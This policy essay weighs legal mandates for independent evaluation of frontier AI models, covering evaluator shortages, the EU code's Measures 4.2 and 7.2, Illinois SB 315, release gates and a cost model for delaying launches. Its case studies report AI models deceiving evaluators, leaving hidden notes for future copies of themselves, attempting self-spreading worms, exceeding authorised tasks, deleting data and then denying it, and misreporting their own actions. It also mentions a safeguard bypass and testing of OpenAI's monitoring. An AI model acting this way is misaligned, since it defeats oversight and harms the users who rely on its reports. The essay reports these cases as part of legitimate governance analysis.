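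Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its model or the software around it. They want findings to lapse automatically when the main assumptions behind them stop being true, with new reviews after major releases and serious incidents. This would make findings more reliable while they lasted, but would need many more evaluator-days than an annual audit.

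### Is it too early for a mandate?

Some critics think a legal duty would come too soon, because it would lock in weak methods, overstretch the few available experts and damage voluntary cooperation. The submission in the German lobbying register argued along these lines against the EU code, and California business groups made a similar case about AI auditing in general. Supporters of a mandate answer that evaluators are scarce partly because nobody has had to hire them.

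New York City's hiring law supports the worry about weak methods, because it required a comparison that could miss obvious bias. A mandate can also require testing at the wrong time, as the EU code arguably does by tying the required outside tests to a model's release. The Hugging Face attack supports a 2026 argument by Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, that external deployment is "no longer the important barrier for harm", because a badly behaved model can do damage during training or internal testing.

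But legislators don't have to prescribe a method. Adan and colleagues describe a standard called AEF-1 for checking whether evaluators had enough access, computing power, time and freedom to reach their own conclusions. Those conditions should stay useful when the tests change. The EU code similarly requires "state-of-the-art" methods without listing them.

An August commentary in Fortune (2026) disagrees with Barnes about the shortage of experts. It argues that METR, Apollo, SecureBio, cybersecurity companies and the major audit firms already have much of the relevant expertise, and that what's missing is a system that requires and rewards independent evaluation. Independent checks would also give insurers a basis for covering AI risks, and insurers could then start buying evaluations.

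Recent growth supports part of this argument. Vals AI nearly quadrupled its staff in 2026 without a mandate, while developers were only promising to use more outside evaluators. Andrew Freedman of the policy nonprofit Fathom, which helped draft language for the FRONTIER AI Act, expects an "influx of capital". Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, also thinks money is a large part of the problem, because evaluators need a viable business model.

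Under other audit mandates, Gujarat's factories and the EU's largest platforms all found auditors, though the audits were often poor. Guaranteed demand seems to produce auditors fairly quickly, but not necessarily skilled ones. Routine tests for every release could also crowd out the custom projects in which METR has found new flaws.

A mandate's effect on cooperation is harder to judge. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology says organisations that are assessed because the law requires it tend to do the minimum, which makes it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan worries more about companies that test voluntarily for show, and thinks strong legal requirements can prevent that.

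The voluntary system is less cooperative than this objection implies. Chan told Axios that evaluators "have to stay on their good side", and he blames that dependence for the short tests and limited access. Some of the evaluators who would supposedly lose good access under a mandate now get only a few days with a model.

Some developers also want a mandate. Google called in June for government-overseen audits of frontier models, and OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, has said the company would prefer Congress to require independent technical assessments. They may hope for a lenient law, but companies that asked for a mandate have less reason to be hostile to the evaluators it requires.

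On balance, the shortage justifies phasing a mandate in but not delaying it. If legislators began with the five leading developers and required outside tests for only the two most serious risks, testing three new models from each developer would take 1,800 evaluator-days a year, or about 16 people. Existing evaluators could probably manage that, and newcomers would know that more work was coming.

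### What a shortage does to the law

The EU code excuses a developer from outside testing if it searches properly and finds no qualified evaluator. Each time a developer uses this exemption, evaluators lose paid work. If developers claimed it for half of the 120 tests in the estimate, the tests would support about 33 jobs instead of 65. Fewer people would train for those jobs, and the next developer would be more likely to find no one qualified.

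The code's security requirements can make the shortage of evaluators worse by ruling out small groups, and location limits the choice further. Adan and colleagues cite a United Nations estimate that only 5% of Africa's AI talent has adequate computing resources. So a developer that wanted to test how its model manipulates people in Kiswahili might struggle to find a local team with the equipment.

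The regulator needs the same experts as the evaluators. METR provides technical assistance to the AI Office, and researchers who advise the office have less time to test models for developers.

Illinois has no exemption for a developer that can't find an auditor, so a shortage of auditors would push developers towards firms that barely meet the requirement for experience with frontier safety experts. The number of audits wouldn't fall, and the state might not be able to tell from the reports that a shortage had affected them.

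In the EU, a shortage of evaluators should at least be recorded, because a developer that uses the exemption for failing to find one must say so in its Model Report. The AI Office could publish how many developers had failed to find an evaluator for each risk, without naming them. A biosecurity lab or hacking specialist deciding whether to enter the market would then know which risks lacked evaluators.

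## Would mandated findings change release decisions?

Developers have changed models and patched safeguards after outside evaluators found problems, but no developer appears to have publicly postponed a release because of an outside evaluator's finding alone. The best-documented disagreement between an evaluator and a developer over a release is from May 2025.

### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

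Anthropic hired Apollo Research to test an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 (a version saved before training was complete) for sabotage and deception. According to Apollo's summary, which Anthropic quotes in the finished model's system card, the snapshot engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model Apollo had studied. In some tests it forged legal documents, left hidden notes for future copies of itself and tried to write self-spreading worms. Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice and that the snapshot wasn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, but still advised against deploying it "either internally or externally".

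Anthropic replied in the same document that its staff had already seen much the same behaviour. They thought the main cause was that the snapshot obeyed harmful instructions too readily, which they hadn't yet fixed when Apollo ran its tests. Anthropic also noted that most of the tests told the model to pursue some goal "at any cost", and that some used implausible details such as a company called SocialMedia Co. But it called the increase over its previous model highly concerning.

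Anthropic then released the finished model without results from the same tests. It had tried similar scenarios in its own automated audits and believed the final version behaved roughly like other models on the market. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* liked the system card overall but found it strange that Anthropic had not hired Apollo again to test the final model after receiving such advice.

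It is hard to tell whether Apollo's advice changed anything. Anthropic didn't release the snapshot Apollo had warned about, so in a narrow sense it followed the advice. But Anthropic says it already knew about the problem, and it might have fixed the model the same way without Apollo. A second round of Apollo's tests would have shown whether the fix worked.

### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved the launch at the end of September because of its own test results. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done and tended to go beyond the tasks users had authorised. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* describes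 this as a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds.

Neither account mentions an outside evaluator of GPT-6.1 Astra. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found the earlier GPT-6 Astra more likely than two older models to carry out simulated attacks it hadn't been authorised to make. But OpenAI had already released GPT-6 Astra.

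The flaws in GPT-6.1 Astra were also defects that paying customers would notice. A customer who asks an agent to tidy a database doesn't want it to delete half the records and then deny it. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company had faced a trade-off because it also wanted the model to give up less easily on hard tasks. A developer has a commercial reason to hold back a product that disobeys its users. That reason is much weaker when the model satisfies its users but endangers other people, for example by helping someone culture a pathogen. The case therefore shows little about how OpenAI would respond to a finding of danger to others.

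### The order that took Fable 5 offline

In June 2026, a finding by outsiders helped take a released model off the market, but only after a government order. Steptoe's *The AI in Your Practice Can Vanish by Government Order* reports that Anthropic had to withdraw Claude Fable 5 three days after launching it. Researchers at Amazon had found a way past the model's safeguards that created a cybersecurity risk. On 12 June the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and a less restricted version, Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

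The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic added safeguards against the weakness Amazon had identified (*Fable's Return and Fallout*). Fable 5 went back on sale the next day. The new filter rejects customers' harmless programming requests more often than before, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*.

Amazon isn't an outside evaluator like METR, since it sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud business. Its finding mattered because officials had the power to cut off access immediately and used it. If no official had been interested, an evaluator with the same evidence could have published a paper, and Anthropic could have kept selling the model while it worked on a filter.

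### Why influence is hard to observe

Evaluators and developers often find the same problem at about the same time, so it is rarely clear who prompted a fix. When METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's monitoring in the summer of 2026, OpenAI was already expanding the system. According to CNA's report on the pilot review, OpenAI said the findings "helped strengthen safeguards", but outsiders can't tell which improvements the company would have made anyway.

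Developers also don't announce most release dates in advance. If an evaluator's report delayed an unannounced launch by ten days, only people at the two organisations would know, and a confidentiality agreement might prevent them from disclosing it. Both have reasons to keep quiet, since the developer would rather take credit for its own caution and the evaluator wants to work there again.

Developers also have fewer ways to respond to findings that arrive shortly before release, because retraining the model would mean missing the launch. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model at that stage, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Apollo's finding on Claude Opus 4 concerned an early snapshot, when Anthropic could still change the model's behaviour during training.

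Developers seem to act much faster on findings that are easy to fix. In its first embedded assessment, METR found a bug that had left some of Anthropic's agents' activity unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed it within 24 hours. But Charnock and colleagues note that METR's public report describes no formal procedure that would have applied if Anthropic had refused to fix it.

### Three ways to give a finding legal force

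A law can require a developer to publish an evaluator's finding, explain how it weighed the finding, or get approval before releasing the model.

Illinois's SB 315 relies on publication of a redacted audit report. It doesn't require the developer to describe how outside evaluators' results affected its decision to release a model.

The EU code relies on developers explaining their release decisions, which Measure 7.2 requires them to do in the Model Report. This rule would have required Anthropic to explain to a regulator how it handled Apollo's advice. Anthropic chose to do something similar in public in 2025, before the code existed.

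Under an approval system, the developer can't release the model until a regulator approves it. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, calls this a "release gate". Regulators would use independent tests to decide whether to authorise a risky model, and could demand more tests, stronger safeguards or further training. None of the laws and codes discussed here gives regulators this role for frontier models in general.

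The FRONTIER AI Act, with its licensed verifiers, falls somewhere between explanation and approval. Fathom (2026) supports the "FRONTIER Act", apparently the same bill, but wants the government to have tools for closing gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". That wording suggests that the bill as introduced would let the government intervene only very late.

Some senators want to go further. A draft Senate bill would let the federal government block unsafe models, and it would also impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed in October that independent auditors verify federal safeguards before developers release covered models (MeriTalk, *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*).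 She released a framework rather than a bill, so it isn't clear what would happen to a model that failed.

| Instrument | What it relies on | Can a developer release the model despite a bad finding? |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Publication | Yes |
| EU code | Explanation | Yes, if it judges the risk acceptable and gives the AI Office its reasons |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Reports from licensed verifiers | Apparently, unless a catastrophe is imminent |
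| Senate negotiators' draft | A government power to block | Yes, unless the government acts |
| Belfield's release gate | Approval | No, until the regulator is satisfied |

When a regulator is slow to act, a model goes on sale if the regulator only has the power to block it, but stays off the market if the developer needs approval first. For a regulator with a small staff and a dozen launches in a month, that difference could matter more than the legal standard the regulator applies.

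### How Measure 4.2 works

Under Measure 4.2 of the EU code, a signatory may proceed with developing, selling or using a model only if the risks "are determined to be acceptable". The signatory makes that determination itself. If it finds the risks unacceptable, or expects that they soon will be, it must act before proceeding. It can hold the model back, restrict it, withdraw it or add safeguards, and must then reassess the risks.

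The signatory judges the model against criteria that the signatory writes itself, within limits. For each of the four risks that every signatory must consider, it must define measurable capability tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. It must also leave a safety margin for errors in its tests, including the chance that testers failed to draw out everything the model can do.

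An outside finding can affect the decision through that margin. In the earlier example, the developer's framework treats a score of 50 on a manipulation scale as unacceptable. Its own testers get 44 from the model, and the usual margin of four points brings the total to 48. If the developer does find a qualified evaluator, who gets 47 from the same model, the same margin brings the total to 51, which is too high to release. The gap also suggests that the developer's testers missed something, which is a reason for a larger margin.

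The developer can still reject the evaluator's score. It might argue that the evaluator made hundreds of attempts with specialised software and that no real user would do so. The developer must take the result into account and justify its conclusion to the AI Office, but the code has no step at which the AI Office accepts or rejects that conclusion before launch. The Commission could investigate afterwards and order changes.

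The code also does not require developers to commit in advance to how they will handle outside findings. A signatory's framework must describe how input from outsiders such as governments influences its decisions, but Measure 1.1 explicitly excludes the results of independent evaluations. The developer accounts for those results only in the Model Report, after it has made its decision.

Evaluators have a better chance of changing the decision after release. The developer must tell the AI Office under what foreseeable conditions its reasons for going ahead would no longer be valid. If one of those conditions occurs, it must update the Model Report and repeat the full risk assessment, which could lead to a withdrawal. For example, a developer might write that its case depends on nobody getting the model to complete more than half of a set of hacking tasks. An evaluator who then got it to complete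 60% would force a new decision. But because the Model Report is confidential, the evaluator wouldn't know the threshold.

### What a delay costs

A simple model helps to show when a finding would change a purely commercial decision. Suppose that delaying a release lets a developer fix the problem and avoid the consequences of releasing a flawed model. The developer delays if

p × F + R + L > C

where p is the probability that a regulator enforces a penalty, F is the size of the penalty, R is the expected damage to the developer's reputation, L is the expected cost of lawsuits, and C is the cost of the delay.

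A developer with annual revenue of $70 billion takes in about $192 million a day. Axios' *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026) gave roughly this annual figure for OpenAI, citing unnamed sources, and OpenAI hasn't confirmed it. The maximum Illinois penalty for a first violation, $1 million, equals about seven and a half minutes of revenue. The maximum EU fine, 3% of turnover, would be $2.1 billion, or about 11 days of revenue.

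During a delay, the developer keeps selling its older models, so it loses only the revenue the new model would have added. Suppose that is 10% of current revenue, or $19 million a day. The table shows how likely the maximum EU fine would have to be to justify a delay if the developer considered only the fine and the lost revenue.

| Length of delay | Cost of the delay | Probability of the maximum EU fine needed to justify it |
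|---|---|---|
| One week | $134 million | 6% |
| Two weeks | $268 million | 13% |
| 30 days | $575 million | 27% |
| 90 days | $1.7 billion | 82% |

Even a guaranteed maximum fine wouldn't justify a delay of more than about 110 days. In Illinois, a guaranteed $1 million penalty would justify a delay of only 75 minutes.

These figures probably overstate how effective the fines are. The Commission has yet to fine a model developer, and a first fine would probably be well below the maximum. The EU also calculates the ceiling from the previous financial year's turnover, which for a fast-growing company is much lower than its current annual rate. If that turnover was $35 billion, the ceiling falls to about $1 billion.

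More importantly, releasing a model after a bad finding may not break any rule. An Illinois developer breaks the law if it violates its own framework, and an EU signatory can lawfully reject an evaluator's result if it has good reasons. When a release breaks no rule, p is close to zero and the size of the fine hardly matters.

### What the calculation leaves out

An order to withdraw a model could cost a developer more than most fines, and the loss would begin immediately. Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days. If a model that brought in 40% of the developer's $70 billion annual revenue were unavailable for that long, the loss would be about $1.5 billion, or around 70% of the maximum EU fine. The real loss would be smaller because some customers would switch to the company's older models. Still, avoiding a one-in-ten chance of such an order would be worth about $150 million, which is more than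 half the cost of a two-week delay.

Lawsuits could matter even more, because a finding that the developer received before release shows what it knew. Suppose a flaw has a 5% chance of causing a serious accident, and victims would recover $5 billion with an evaluator's report but only $1 billion without it, because they could prove little. The expected cost of lawsuits is then $250 million with the report and $50 million without it. A 5% chance of the maximum EU fine adds $105 million in either case. Without the report, the total is $155 million, which is less than the $268 million cost of a two-week delay, so the developer releases the model. With the report, the total is $355 million, so the developer waits.

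In this example, the finding changes the decision even though the law and the chance of a fine stay the same. But the same logic gives a developer a reason to avoid creating the report. Charnock and colleagues warn that companies may be reluctant to share board minutes, incident reports and unredacted documents with evaluators, because sharing them could make them subject to compelled disclosure. A mandate would limit such avoidance by making the evaluation compulsory, though the developer could still press for narrow questions.

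Investors could push for or against a release. ETV Bharat reports that Anthropic is preparing to go public, and anyone buying its shares would want to know about a safety problem that could take a leading model off the market. But some investors would probably welcome METR's finding that the company's progress had sped up.

Pressure from staff is another factor that the formula leaves out. A safety team that has lost an argument with the product team can reopen it if an outside report supports its position, and researchers who disagree with a launch can resign. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers may make staff there more hesitant to use a report this way. Nobody has measured how much staff pressure affects release dates.

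The cost of delay also depends on what competitors do. A developer that postpones a launch alone may lose customers for good, while one whose competitors face the same rule mostly gets the revenue later. A mandate that applied to every leading developer would therefore reduce the cost of delay, so a smaller penalty could be enough to change the decision.

### Does a written answer change anything?

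Having to answer an evaluator in writing could change some decisions even if the developer remains free to proceed, because someone has to read the finding before launch and sign a reason for rejecting it. Under the EU code, signatories can show that they have divided responsibility properly by having a board committee or similar body oversee risk and an executive who doesn't also run research or products monitor it. In a company organized this way, people other than the one who wants to launch the model would see the answer.

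A developer that has explained to a regulator in writing why it rejected a warning also can't claim, if an accident follows, that the warning never reached the right people. This increases the expected cost of lawsuits in the formula and makes it easier for the Commission to show that a breach was intentional or negligent.

Developers' answers also help outsiders spot gaps. While explaining its decision, Anthropic admitted that it never repeated Apollo's tests on the final Claude Opus 4. METR's November report led to a similar exchange. Anthropic's safety framework includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research, and Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that the company appeared to have crossed it already (Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish promised that the company would soon publish its own analysis, including where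 it stood against the framework. Without a legal duty to answer, though, Anthropic decides when to publish and how much to explain.

Charnock and colleagues would go further than Measure 7.2 by requiring developers to publish a list of the recommendations they will adopt, with a plan and a timetable, and to give reasons for declining the others.

Evidence from the EU's online platforms is less encouraging. X had to answer its auditor publicly and still declined the recommendations on its systemic-risk duties. An AI developer could satisfy Measure 7.2 with a short paragraph saying it considered the evaluator's input and found the remaining risk acceptable. The public won't see that paragraph, so only the AI Office can object to it.

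More than a dozen advocacy groups, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, reached a similar conclusion about transparency in a September letter to Senate leaders, published by ARI (2026). They wrote that transparency "will continue to fall short" without binding federal standards that the government sets and enforces. They also want mandatory, independent audits.

Requiring a developer to answer findings in writing is most likely to matter when the release decision is close and someone with power can reject the answer. The requirement may lead the developer to spend two weeks on a fix or repeat a test it would rather skip. It probably won't lead the developer to give up a quarter's revenue from a flagship model, because the developer can always find some uncertainty in the evaluator's method, and often that uncertainty will be real.

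### What approval would change

The locked-out evaluator had ten business days (two calendar weeks) of testing left. Finishing the test before release would cost the $70 billion developer about $268 million.

If the law only requires publication, the developer can release the model on schedule and deal with the report when it appears. If the law also requires an explanation, the developer must tell the AI Office why it went ahead with half a test and a false log entry, and it may decide to delay release by two weeks so it can give a better answer. Under an approval system, the developer gains nothing by locking the evaluator out, because it can't sell the model until someone completes the test, so the quickest way to market is to let the evaluator back in.

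Requiring approval would also make mistakes more harmful. If the developer in this case is right that an artificial test setup caused the behaviour, customers would wait two weeks for nothing. With few qualified evaluators, models could also queue for testing, delaying developers through no fault of their own. A deadline for the regulator's decision would limit the delay, but an understaffed regulator might then approve models it hadn't properly examined.

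A release gate also doesn't stop a developer from using a model internally, as OpenAI was doing before the Hugging Face attack. While waiting for approval, the developer might use the model to write code and run experiments. Belfield's plan would address part of this problem by requiring a risk assessment, and perhaps eventually approval, before a developer starts a large training run. Regulators would then have to judge a model that doesn't exist yet, without test results.
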